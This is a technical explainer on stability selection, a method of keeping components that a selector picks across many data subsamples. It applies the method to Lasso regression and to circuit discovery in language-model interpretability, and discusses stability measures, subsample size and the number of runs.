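# Stability selection: keeping only the components that are chosen again and again across subsamples of the data

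## What stability selection does

Stability selection is a statistical procedure for finding which of an algorithm's selections persist when the data change slightly. It takes an algorithm that picks a few items out of many, such as genes that predict how much of a vitamin a bacterium makes or connections inside a neural network, runs it on many random subsamples of the data, and keeps only the items picked in a large share of the runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) named the procedure and developed its theory in *Stability Selection*, with a focus on datasets in which the candidates far outnumber the observations. Since 2025, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have applied similar procedures to their own search algorithms.

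A component is anything a selection algorithm can keep or drop, such as a regression variable, a neuron, an edge between two parts of a network, or a learned feature. The number of components is p. Stability selection treats the selection algorithm, called the selector, as a black box that takes in a dataset and returns a set of components.

Running a selector once produces a list with no measure of its uncertainty. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show this with data on *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that produces riboflavin (vitamin B2). They had 115 samples, each with a riboflavin production rate and the activity of 4,088 genes. They left six genes alone and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, which broke any real link between those genes and riboflavin production. A standard selector, tuned as usual to best predict held-out data, still chose 14 of the shuffled genes,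 and its list gave no way to tell them from the unshuffled ones. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead ranked the genes by how often the selector chose them across subsamples, the top four were all unshuffled. The test was fairly easy because they had drawn the six unshuffled genes from the 200 most strongly associated with riboflavin production, but the single run had the same advantage.

### The three steps

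1. Subsample: draw a random half of the dataset without replacement, and do this B times.
2. Select: run the selector on each subsample and record the set of components it returns.
3. Count and threshold: for each component, work out the selection frequency, which is the share of the B subsamples on which the selector returned it. Keep every component whose selection frequency reaches a threshold τ.

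In symbols, if S(Aⱼ) is the set that the selector returns on subsample Aⱼ, then component k has selection frequency

f(k) = (number of subsamples j for which k is in S(Aⱼ)) / B

and the kept set is {k : f(k) ≥ τ}. The letter τ is the notation of Shah and Samworth (2018), in *Variable selection with error control*, who later reworked the theory; Meinshausen and Bühlmann write π_thr for the same number. They find about 100 subsamples sufficient in practice, and report that thresholds anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results.

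This made-up example has six components, A to F, and ten subsamples. A tick means the selector returned that component on that subsample.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Votes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 9 | 0.9 |
| C | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 6 | 0.6 |
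| D | | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | 3 | 0.3 |
| E | | | | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | 2 | 0.2 |
| F | | | | | | | | | | | 0 | 0.0 |

A threshold of τ = 0.6 keeps A, B and C, while τ = 0.9 keeps only A and B. A researcher with only subsample 2 would have reported A, B and D, with no reason to trust A more than D, even though A appears in all ten runs and D in only three.

The selector returned three components every time, so the selection size q, the average number of components per subsample, is 3. With most selectors, the number varies between subsamples. C's frequency of 0.6 exactly meets the lower threshold, so one fewer selection would have removed it, which is a good reason to draw more than ten subsamples. This frequency describes only how the selector behaves on halves of this dataset, and doesn't mean that C has a 60% chance of being relevant.

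### Two selectors

The selector in the riboflavin example was the Lasso (short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"). It fits a linear model, in which each variable k gets a coefficient βₖ, by making the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ xᵢₖβₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

The first term is the squared prediction error over the observations i. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Because of the penalty's shape, many coefficients end up at zero, and the Lasso "selects" the variables with nonzero coefficients.

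Take the easiest case, where the variables are uncorrelated and on a common scale, so that one can treat each coefficient separately. Let b be the coefficient that would minimise the prediction error alone. Moving the coefficient from zero towards b by a tiny amount ε lowers the squared error by about 2|b|ε and raises the penalty by λε. If 2|b| is smaller than λ, the move costs more than it saves and the coefficient stays at exactly zero. If 2|b| is larger, the coefficient stops λ/2 short of b. (A penalty on the squares of the coefficients charges only λε² for that first tiny step, which is next to nothing, so it shrinks coefficients without removing any.)

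With λ = 1, b = 0.90 gives a coefficient of 0.40, b = 0.52 gives 0.02, and b = 0.48 gives zero. Replacing a few observations can easily move b from 0.52 to 0.48. The variable then drops off the list, although the evidence for it has hardly changed.

In an example from *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026), the Lasso selected seven of eight features. Five of the seven were selected in over 90% of repeated fits, the number of cylinders in 75%, and horsepower in 70%. Those fits kept every observation and randomly perturbed the quantity that the Lasso minimises, so the percentages measure something similar to stability under subsampling. A list of the seven features without the percentages would not have shown that two were selected less consistently than the rest.

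The second kind of selector is circuit discovery, which comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A circuit is a subnetwork that, according to its discoverers, carries out one behaviour of the network. The search starts by representing the model as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) does this for the language model GPT-2 small. The nodes are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which transform the information at each position. An edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges.

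Next the researcher needs a concept dataset, the inputs that define the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, one input might be "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should predict "are". Hanna and colleagues pair each clean input like this with a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". Activation patching measures how much an edge matters by running the model on the clean input, swapping in the value the edge carries on the corrupted input, and seeing how much the prediction changes. Doing this for every edge and every input is slow.

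Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effect for all edges at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by a gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes as the input to the receiving node changes. The estimate fails when the gradient is close to zero at the clean input even though the full swap would matter. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs (they use five). The simplest selection rule is then to keep the highest-scoring share of edges and drop the rest. The cutoff acts as a threshold, like λ/2 in the Lasso, so an edge just above it can fall below when a few examples change.

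Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, call a circuit found from one dataset a point estimate, a single figure without an error bar. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, address this by resampling the data and looking for edges with consistent scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that their filter removes edges that score positive on some samples and negative on others. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, come closer to full stability selection. They subsample the concept dataset, rerun the discovery algorithm and count votes for each component, and they add a guarantee against small edits to the dataset.

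Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit on its own reproduces what the whole model does. They test this with ablation, which removes a part's contribution by replacing its value with an uninformative one, such as the value from a corrupted input, an average over many inputs, or zero. Hanna and colleagues repeat others' warning that zero may lie so far outside a network's normal range that ablating even an unimportant part breaks the model. They ablate every edge outside the circuit and score the result on a scale where 0 is the whole model's performance on corrupted inputs and 1 is its performance on clean ones. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85.

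Neurons and edges are parts of the model itself, but the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from a separate network. The SAE learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will represent one thing, whereas a single neuron often responds to several. Each training run produces its own dictionary, so counting how often a feature is selected across runs requires first matching the features between dictionaries.

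### Where the procedure came from

Statisticians used resampling to stabilize unstable algorithms well before 2008. Shah and Samworth connect stability selection with bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging fits the same predictor to many bootstrap samples (samples drawn with replacement from the original data) and combines the predictions. Subagging, which Bühlmann and Bin Yu analysed in 2002, uses subsamples instead. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also point to consensus clustering, a method Monti and colleagues published in 2003 for finding groupings of the data that persist under resampling.

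The most similar earlier method is *Bolasso* (Bach, 2008), which runs the Lasso on bootstrap samples and keeps only the variables that every run selects. Bach proved that if λ shrinks at a particular rate as the dataset grows, the Lasso selects each relevant variable with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast, while each irrelevant variable still has some chance of being selected and some chance of being left out. Keeping only the variables selected in all of many separate datasets would therefore remove the irrelevant ones. Because only one dataset is available in practice, *Bolasso* uses bootstrap samples of it instead.

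Requiring a variable to be selected in every run is strict, though. Bach used 128 bootstrap samples. If a relevant variable had a 99% chance of selection in each run, independently of the others, it would be selected in all 128 only 28% of the time. Bach's proof therefore assumes that the number of runs does not grow too quickly relative to the amount of data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (preprint 2008, journal article 2010) relaxed the rule. They keep a variable if the fraction of runs that select it reaches a threshold, which can be below 1. Their method can use any selector in place of the Lasso, and it comes with an upper bound on the expected number of false selections, which helps to set the threshold.

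They stress that the result is "not a new variable selection technique" and that its purpose is to improve existing ones. A component that the selector never picks gets no votes, however much it matters, so no choice of τ will recover it. More generally, Shah and Samworth say the most one can hope for is that the procedure keeps the components its selector is likely to choose and leaves out those it is unlikely to choose.

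### Stable, more than chance, in use

A high selection frequency is direct evidence only that the selector would choose the component again on similar data. It does not directly establish whether the component was selected often by chance or whether the model uses it.

Some of the votes in the table could be due to luck. If the selector had picked three of the six components at random on every subsample, each component would have had an even chance each time, and its probability of getting six or more votes out of ten would have been 386/1024, or about 38%. Random picking would therefore often produce a result like C's six votes. The probability of nine or more votes would have been about 1%, so luck is a much less plausible explanation for A and B. With real selectors, lucky votes are more likely than this calculation suggests, because the choices on different subsamples are not independent.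 The subsamples are overlapping halves of the full dataset, so a coincidence in the dataset tends to recur in them and collect votes.

Only an intervention can settle whether the model uses a component. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) reruns the pruning step of a circuit search on fixed data under different settings and counts how often each edge survives. Parekh says that this count provides no formal control of false discoveries, and tests causal relevance separately by activation patching. On 20 prompts, patching the nodes of the stable circuit shifted the model's output towards the substituted answer by 19.4 on average, against 1.6 for the same number of other nodes with matched influence scores. The link between stability and effect on the output was much weaker for individual edges. In an analysis with three pruning settings, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the estimated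 effect of ablating it was 0.29. With three settings the stability score can take only three values, which probably lowers the correlation, but a correlation this low does not justify treating stability as a measure of importance.

Conversely, a faithful circuit is not necessarily stable. Méloux and colleagues point out that several different circuits can satisfy the usual tests equally well.

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes a similar separation when searching DNA and RNA sequences for predictive patterns. The software checks first whether the same features appear under random subsampling, then whether each feature on its own is associated with the outcome, and finally whether the model loses accuracy when a feature is removed. The second check is weaker than a test that compares the whole search against chance, because among thousands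 of candidate patterns some will be associated with the outcome by accident.

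## How much interpretability results change when the data change

It makes sense to measure how unstable a selector is before trying to stabilise it. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) describes the typical method, which is to draw many bootstrap samples of the dataset, run the selector on each, and compare the sets it returns. If the sets are nearly identical, choosing components by how often they appear across them will change the result little.

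### Measuring overlap

The most common way to compare two sets is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The Jaccard index is 1 when two sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the ten-run example above, the selector returned A, B and C on subsample 1 and A, B and D on subsample 2. Two components are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the index is 2/4 = 0.5, even though each set shares two thirds of its members with the other. For more than two sets, the index is usually averaged over all pairs. The ten runs make 45 pairs, with an average index of 0.62.

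Some of that overlap would happen by chance. A selector that picked three of the six components at random every time would have an average index of about 0.37. Chance overlap grows with the share of components selected. Suppose two runs each pick 70% of a large number of components at random. About 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the components will be in both sets and about 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% will be in at least one, so the expected index is close to 0.49/0.91 = 0.54. If each run picks only 2%, the expected index is about 0.01. An index of 0.54 is therefore far better than chance for the small sets but not for the large ones, and a researcher can raise the index just by loosening the cutoff.

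Nogueira and colleagues tested 15 published stability measures against five requirements. A measure should work for sets of different sizes, fall as the selections become more variable, stay within fixed limits, reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and have the same expected value whenever selection is random. None of the 15 met all five, and the Jaccard index fails only the last. The measure they propose instead needs nothing beyond the selection frequencies f(k):

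Φ = 1 − (average of s²(k) over all p components) / [(q/p)(1 − q/p)]

s²(k) = B/(B − 1) × f(k)(1 − f(k))

Here s²(k) is the variance of component k's selection across the B runs. It is zero if the component is picked in every run or in none, and largest if it is picked in half of them. The denominator is the average variance expected if every run picked its components at random. Φ is therefore 1 when all the sets are identical, and averages 0 when components are picked at random.

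In the ten-run example, the average variance is 0.13. The selector picks half the components, so the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and Φ = 1 − 0.13/0.25 = 0.48. Because every run returned three components, we can also calculate Φ more simply from the overlap between runs. Two runs share 2.22 components on average, compared with 1.5 expected by chance and a maximum of 3, so Φ = (2.22 − 1.5)/(3 − 1.5) = 0.48.

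Φ equals Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for how well several doctors agree when they classify the same patients. Here each run corresponds to a doctor and each component to a patient. Nogueira and colleagues borrow the usual scale for kappa, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, but this scale is only a convention. They also derive confidence intervals, which reflect the limited number of runs, so a researcher can narrow them by running the selector more often without collecting more data. Because Φ is a single number for the whole selection, the researcher still needs the individual frequencies to find out which components are unstable.

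### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues applied this kind of test to circuit discovery, using the plain Jaccard index. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, Greater-Than (completing a range of years with a later year) and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model might have to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

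The version of their paper published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, first looks at how much an edge's effect varies from one input to the next. For GPT-2 small on two of the tasks, they used activation patching to compute each edge's causal effect exactly. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. With the fast EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

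Circuit discovery methods average each edge's score over a dataset, so a circuit can be stable even when scores vary between inputs. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs reduces the typical error to about 10% of the mean. An error that small can still move an edge into or out of the circuit if its score is close to the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues also attribute the amplification of small differences to the averaging and selection steps, and they expect other discovery methods to have the same problem.

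They drew 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset and ran EAP-IG on every one. They also generated new datasets, and paraphrased the prompts for every task except subject-verb agreement, where the prompts were too simple. The average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was:

| Model and task | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
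| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should average at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable, and only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement reaches that threshold. The threshold is demanding for very small circuits, because two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of only 5/7, or 0.71. In a separate test of different settings, the IOI circuits for the instruction-tuned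 Llama had between 3 and 12 edges.

Bootstrap samples gave less consistent circuits than entirely new datasets, which is odd because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but the datasets in the two tests probably differed in some other respect, such as size. The error rates also suggest such a difference. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test and on only 15% with new datasets.

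Changing the method while keeping the data fixed could matter even more. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama, and one of the resulting circuits for IOI had an index of 0.07 with the median circuit. In GPT-2 small, they also corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words, and the circuit depended on the amount of noise.

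These circuits are still far from random. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and obtained 330 circuits. All of them left out the same 98.6% of the model's 32,491 edges and differed only in which of the remaining 464 they included. The most frequent edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

### Three kinds of variance

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance in circuit results. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when researchers draw new data from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is how much the circuit's faithfulness differs between individual inputs, which can be large even when the circuit is faithful on average.

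They attribute part of the resampling variance to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient, which gives an inaccurate score if the value changes mostly where the gradient is small. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 9 while the gradient is 0, then from 9 to 10 while the gradient is 2. With an average gradient of 1, EAP-IG gives a score of 10 × 1 = 10, but the change affected the output by 0 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 2.

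Their alternative, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step. They prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives a larger absolute score to the branch whose patching changes the output more, and that EAP-IG's scoring method does not always do so. Real networks are more complicated, so the proof covers only a simplified case.

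They tested CEAP on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, another family of language models, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's average Jaccard index was about the same as EAP-IG's or higher, and its circuits were similarly faithful. These results support CEAP as an improvement, but four subsamples give only six pairs of circuits per comparison. The proof concerns the accuracy of the scores, and inaccurate scores can still be stable, so the evidence for greater stability comes only from the experiments.

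Even with better scoring, circuits can still change when prompts are rephrased. Wu and colleagues identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task. This is compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, because a circuit averaged over many prompts can combine several mechanisms and still be similar each time it is computed. Resampling a dataset with a fixed mix of templates would not reveal that the circuit combines several mechanisms either.

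Wu and colleagues also checked whether models with very few nonzero weights use a single circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates increased as the models became sparser. But for one of the two coding tasks they tested, the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased about as much, so the circuits may have been sharing more edges in general. Without the comparison between tasks, the result would have looked like evidence for a single circuit.

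Sample-wise variance comes mostly from the faithfulness score, which divides the circuit's response by the full model's. Suppose switching from the corrupted to the clean input shifts the full model's output by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.45. The score is then 0.9, close to the ideal of 1. If the shifts are 0.01 and 0.06, the score is 6, although the gap between circuit and model is 0.05 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores tended to occur on inputs where the full model's response was close to zero. On these inputs, the main edges contribute much less than usual and the minor edges only slightly less, so a circuit of fixed size also captures a smaller share of the response.

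### Different circuits that perform alike

Two circuits extracted from different samples of the same distribution can differ and both be correct. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model receives a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They built the sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed control. For each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits per condition from independently drawn data, 75 in total. They selected edges with ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set amount.

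In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 between circuits from the same word-frequency band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. In the smallest model, the averages were 0.795 and 0.763. Most of the variation therefore came from redrawing the data, and word frequency added only a little.

The differences had almost no effect on performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran circuits on test data from other draws of the same band, and accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its value on the circuit's own draw. This held even for the largest model, in which only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three circuits from a band. They also added the edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition to the edges common to all five. This improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on the condition the added edges came from. Switching to neighbouring pruning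 thresholds changed the size of the circuits two- or threefold but barely affected this result.

The edges common to all five conditions were not enough on their own. They recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. Bach's rule of keeping only what every run selects would have broken these circuits, while a threshold of 0.6 kept them working. (The counts here are across conditions, so they do not show which threshold is best for subsamples of one dataset.)

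A test that never detects a real difference would have given the same results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task in which a cue word determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different parts for the two rules. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

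A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but worked on each other's data. This evidence comes from one family of models and two simple tasks, and Bayat Makou and colleagues do not claim that every difference between circuits is harmless. Many differences matter when the prompts change. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, for example with different syntax. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. The median Jaccard index was 0.55 for these pairs and 0.54 for pairs where both circuits did, so overlap alone did not distinguish the two groups.

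Two circuits can therefore differ without either being wrong. To check, a researcher can run each circuit on the data that produced the other. If both circuits reproduce the model's behaviour on both datasets, the edges they do not share are probably interchangeable, and a low selection frequency for one of those edges does not make it a false selection. If each circuit works only on its own data, the datasets probably involve different mechanisms, and the researcher should analyse them separately instead of pooling the votes. If the circuits do not work well even on their own data, the differences between them cannot be attributed to interchangeable edges. This is a concern for the bootstrap results of Méloux and colleagues, where the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs on average.

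## Drawing the subsamples and counting selections

Subsampling substitutes for collecting new data, so the subsamples should differ from one another as new datasets would. Whether they do depends first on what the researcher treats as a single observation.

### The unit to resample

Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, as do Shah and Samworth. Prompts for a language model often violate this assumption, because researchers tend to write a few templates and fill in different names and places. Prompts from the same template are much more alike than prompts from different templates.

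Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, 200 from each of five templates, and a share ρ of the variance in an edge's score comes from differences between templates. If a single prompt's score has variance 1, the edge's average score has variance

ρ/5 + (1 − ρ)/1,000

With 1,000 independent prompts, the variance would be 1/1,000. With ρ = 0.1 it is 0.0209, the same as for 48 independent prompts. With ρ = 0.5, the dataset is equivalent to about 10 independent prompts. Adding another 1,000 prompts from the same templates shrinks only the second term, so for ρ = 0.1 the equivalent number rises only from 48 to 49.

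Drawing single prompts hides this problem. A given template contributes about 100 prompts to a random half, and between 88 and 112 in roughly 95% of draws, so every subsample has almost the same mix of templates. Suppose an edge scores 1 on every prompt from one template and 0 on all the others, and the selector keeps edges with an average score of at least 0.15. The edge averages close to 0.2 in every half, so its selection frequency is practically 1. If the researcher instead draws two whole templates at a time, the edge averages 0.5 when its template is one of the two and 0 otherwise, so its selection frequency is 0.4.

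Both frequencies are correct, but the first describes what would happen with new prompts from the same five templates, and the second with new templates. A researcher who claims to have found the circuit for subject-verb agreement needs the second. The difference can matter in practice. Wu and colleagues' agreement templates fell into two groups with almost no edges in common.

Five templates are too few to subsample a hundred times, because there are only ten ways to choose two of them and most runs would repeat earlier ones. With 20 templates, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten.

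The same reasoning applies to sentences from one document or repeated measurements of one patient. *penalizedclr* (2024), a software package for matched-pair data, draws half of the pairs without splitting any. Circuit researchers should likewise keep each clean prompt together with its corrupted version.

### The size and type of subsample

Meinshausen and Bühlmann chose half-samples because they most closely resemble the bootstrap and are cheaper to compute. The resemblance is easy to see for an average. If the scores have variance s², the average of m examples drawn without replacement from n varies between draws with variance

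(s²/m)(1 − m/n)

For m = n/2 this equals s²/n, which is also the variance of an average over a bootstrap sample of n examples. The average would vary by roughly the same amount between new datasets of size n.

Shah and Samworth point out that a selection frequency from half-samples estimates the chance of selection on n/2 examples, so it is generally a biased estimate of the chance on n. The full dataset's average already differs from the true value by chance, and that error adds to the variation between halves. A component with weak but real effects will often be selected less frequently than if the selector used all the data each time. Shah and Samworth hope that averaging many runs improves stability enough to outweigh this bias.

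They also changed how the halves are drawn. In their version, the researcher splits the dataset at random into two disjoint halves, runs the selector on both, and then makes a new split. These complementary pairs use every example equally often (apart from one left over when n is odd). The two halves are also independent samples, which the error bounds in the next section rely on. If the selector is itself random, it needs a separate random draw for each half. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which adds random noise to the data as well as subsampling them, therefore draws new noise for each half. The meaning of B varies between papers. Many authors use it for the number of pairs, as does *penalizedclr*, where the default of B = 100 means 200 runs.

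The subsamples can also be smaller than half the data. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, split the data into L disjoint parts and run the selector on each. A larger L gives more independent selections per split, but each is based on less data. The table shows the effect for a selector that keeps edges with an average score of at least 0.10, when scores vary between examples with a standard deviation of 0.5. It gives the approximate chance of selection for a relevant edge with a true average of 0.15 and an irrelevant edge with a true average of 0.

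| Examples in the subsample | Relevant edge | Irrelevant edge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the full dataset) | 92% | 0.2% |
| 100 (L = 2) | 84% | 2% |
| 50 (L = 4) | 76% | 8% |
| 25 (L = 8) | 69% | 16% |

As the subsamples shrink, the two edges become harder to tell apart on any single run, and extra independent runs can make up for this only to a point.

Beinrucker and colleagues found that subsample size made little difference. They simulated datasets with 500 observations and 1,000 variables, 20 of them informative, ranked the variables by selection frequency, and counted the informative ones in the top 20. When half-samples improved on the plain Lasso, quarters and eighths generally did slightly better. In a second test, they set the threshold so that their own bound allowed at most one false selection on average. Smaller subsamples then found more of the relevant variables in every dataset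 except the riboflavin data, where an eighth of the dataset is only 14 samples. Part of that gain came from the bound, which permits lower thresholds for smaller subsamples.

Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, take the stricter view that the subsample size should always be n/2 and should not be tuned, because the proof of the 2010 error bound depends on that size. They are right about that bound, and Beinrucker and colleagues had to derive a new one for other sizes. A researcher who wants to use the standard bounds should draw subsamples of size n/2.

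Beinrucker and colleagues also split the candidate features at random, so that the selector is run on only some of them at a time. They tested this on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, selecting 1,000 of 48,416 candidate features to train a classifier. Splitting the features into ten groups reduced the classifier's error from 8.1% to 7.4% after 50 rounds of training, and from 2.0% to 1.8% after 1,600. Changing the number of examples per subsample had no clear effect on the error.

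A bootstrap sample of n examples contains on average about 63% of the dataset, with many examples appearing more than once. Repeats can cause problems for a selector tuned on held-out data, because copies of one example can land in both the training and held-out parts. Shah and Samworth report that bootstrap sampling gives very similar selection frequencies to complementary pairs, but that most of their theory no longer applies. The bootstrap is adequate for describing instability, which is what Méloux and colleagues used it for, but it has no obvious advantage for stability selection.

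Anani and colleagues use independent deletion, which leaves out each example with the same probability d, regardless of the others. They need this scheme for their guarantee against edits to the dataset, but it makes the subsample size vary from run to run. With 50 images and d = 0.6, the settings they use for image classifiers, a run keeps 20 images on average and usually between 13 and 27.

Higher deletion probabilities need more data. When deletion left only about zero to three of the 50 images, the circuits became clearly less accurate, but this problem disappeared with 1,000 images. For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues report deletion probabilities of up to 0.99 with 100 prompts per task. With these settings, a run at the highest probability would keep one prompt on average, and 37% of runs would keep none. Anyone who copies them needs a larger dataset or at least a rule for empty subsamples.

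### The number of runs

Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider 100 subsamples sufficient, and Hofner and colleagues agree for most situations. The standard error of a selection frequency shows how precise 100 runs are:

standard error = √(f(1 − f)/B)

| Frequency f | B = 100 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

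With 100 runs and a threshold of 0.6, components with frequencies of 0.57 and 0.63 are both less than one standard error from the threshold, so repeating the procedure with a different random seed could easily reverse which one is selected. With 1,000 runs, each is about two standard errors away. The formula treats the runs as independent draws from a fixed dataset, so it is only approximate for complementary pairs, where the examples in one half determine the examples in the other.

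Like the confidence intervals for Φ, the standard error covers only the noise from using a limited number of subsamples. With enough subsamples, a researcher with 20 prompts can estimate very precisely how the selector behaves on halves of those 20 prompts, but the standard error doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different set of prompts.

One can keep drawing subsamples until the results settle instead of fixing B in advance. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) proposes recalculating Φ, the overall stability measure from the previous section, after each new subsample and plotting it with a confidence band. Once the curve is flat, more subsamples add little. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) repeats an earlier rule of thumb of 200 subsamples for the Lasso, but finds that its own method, which first reduces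 the correlations between variables, needs fewer. On riboflavin data, Φ settled at 0.75 after almost 50 subsamples.

Φ averages over all the components, so its curve can flatten while individual frequencies are still changing. This matters when the result depends on one borderline component. After 200 runs, a frequency of 0.6 still has a standard error of 0.035. It is sensible to start with 100 runs and add more if any component that matters to the conclusion is within two standard errors of the threshold.

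### The strictness of the selector

A selector that returns every component gives them all a frequency of 1, and a selector that returns very few cannot give many components a high frequency. More exactly, the frequencies of all the components add up to q, so at most q/τ components can reach the threshold. With q = 30 and τ = 0.6, the limit is 50. (Hofner and colleagues give the limit as q, which is slightly too low. If a selector returns two of three components and picks each possible pair equally often, all three have a frequency of 2/3, and a threshold of 0.6 keeps all three.)

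The most direct way to control strictness is to fix q. With the Lasso, the researcher lowers the penalty λ until q variables have entered the model. In circuit discovery, the researcher keeps the q highest-scoring edges. Hofner and colleagues use boosting, which builds a model in small steps, and run it until q different variables have entered. Each step fits every variable separately to the current model's errors, picks the variable that explains them best, and adds a small fraction of its fit (10%, say) to the model.

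Hofner and colleagues advise making q large enough to include all the relevant variables, because the vote across subsamples can remove extra variables but not add missing ones. Simulations by Beinrucker and colleagues support this, as the procedure often found the most of the 20 informative variables when q was above 20. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also recommend a penalty that selects somewhat too many variables when the researcher can try only one setting.

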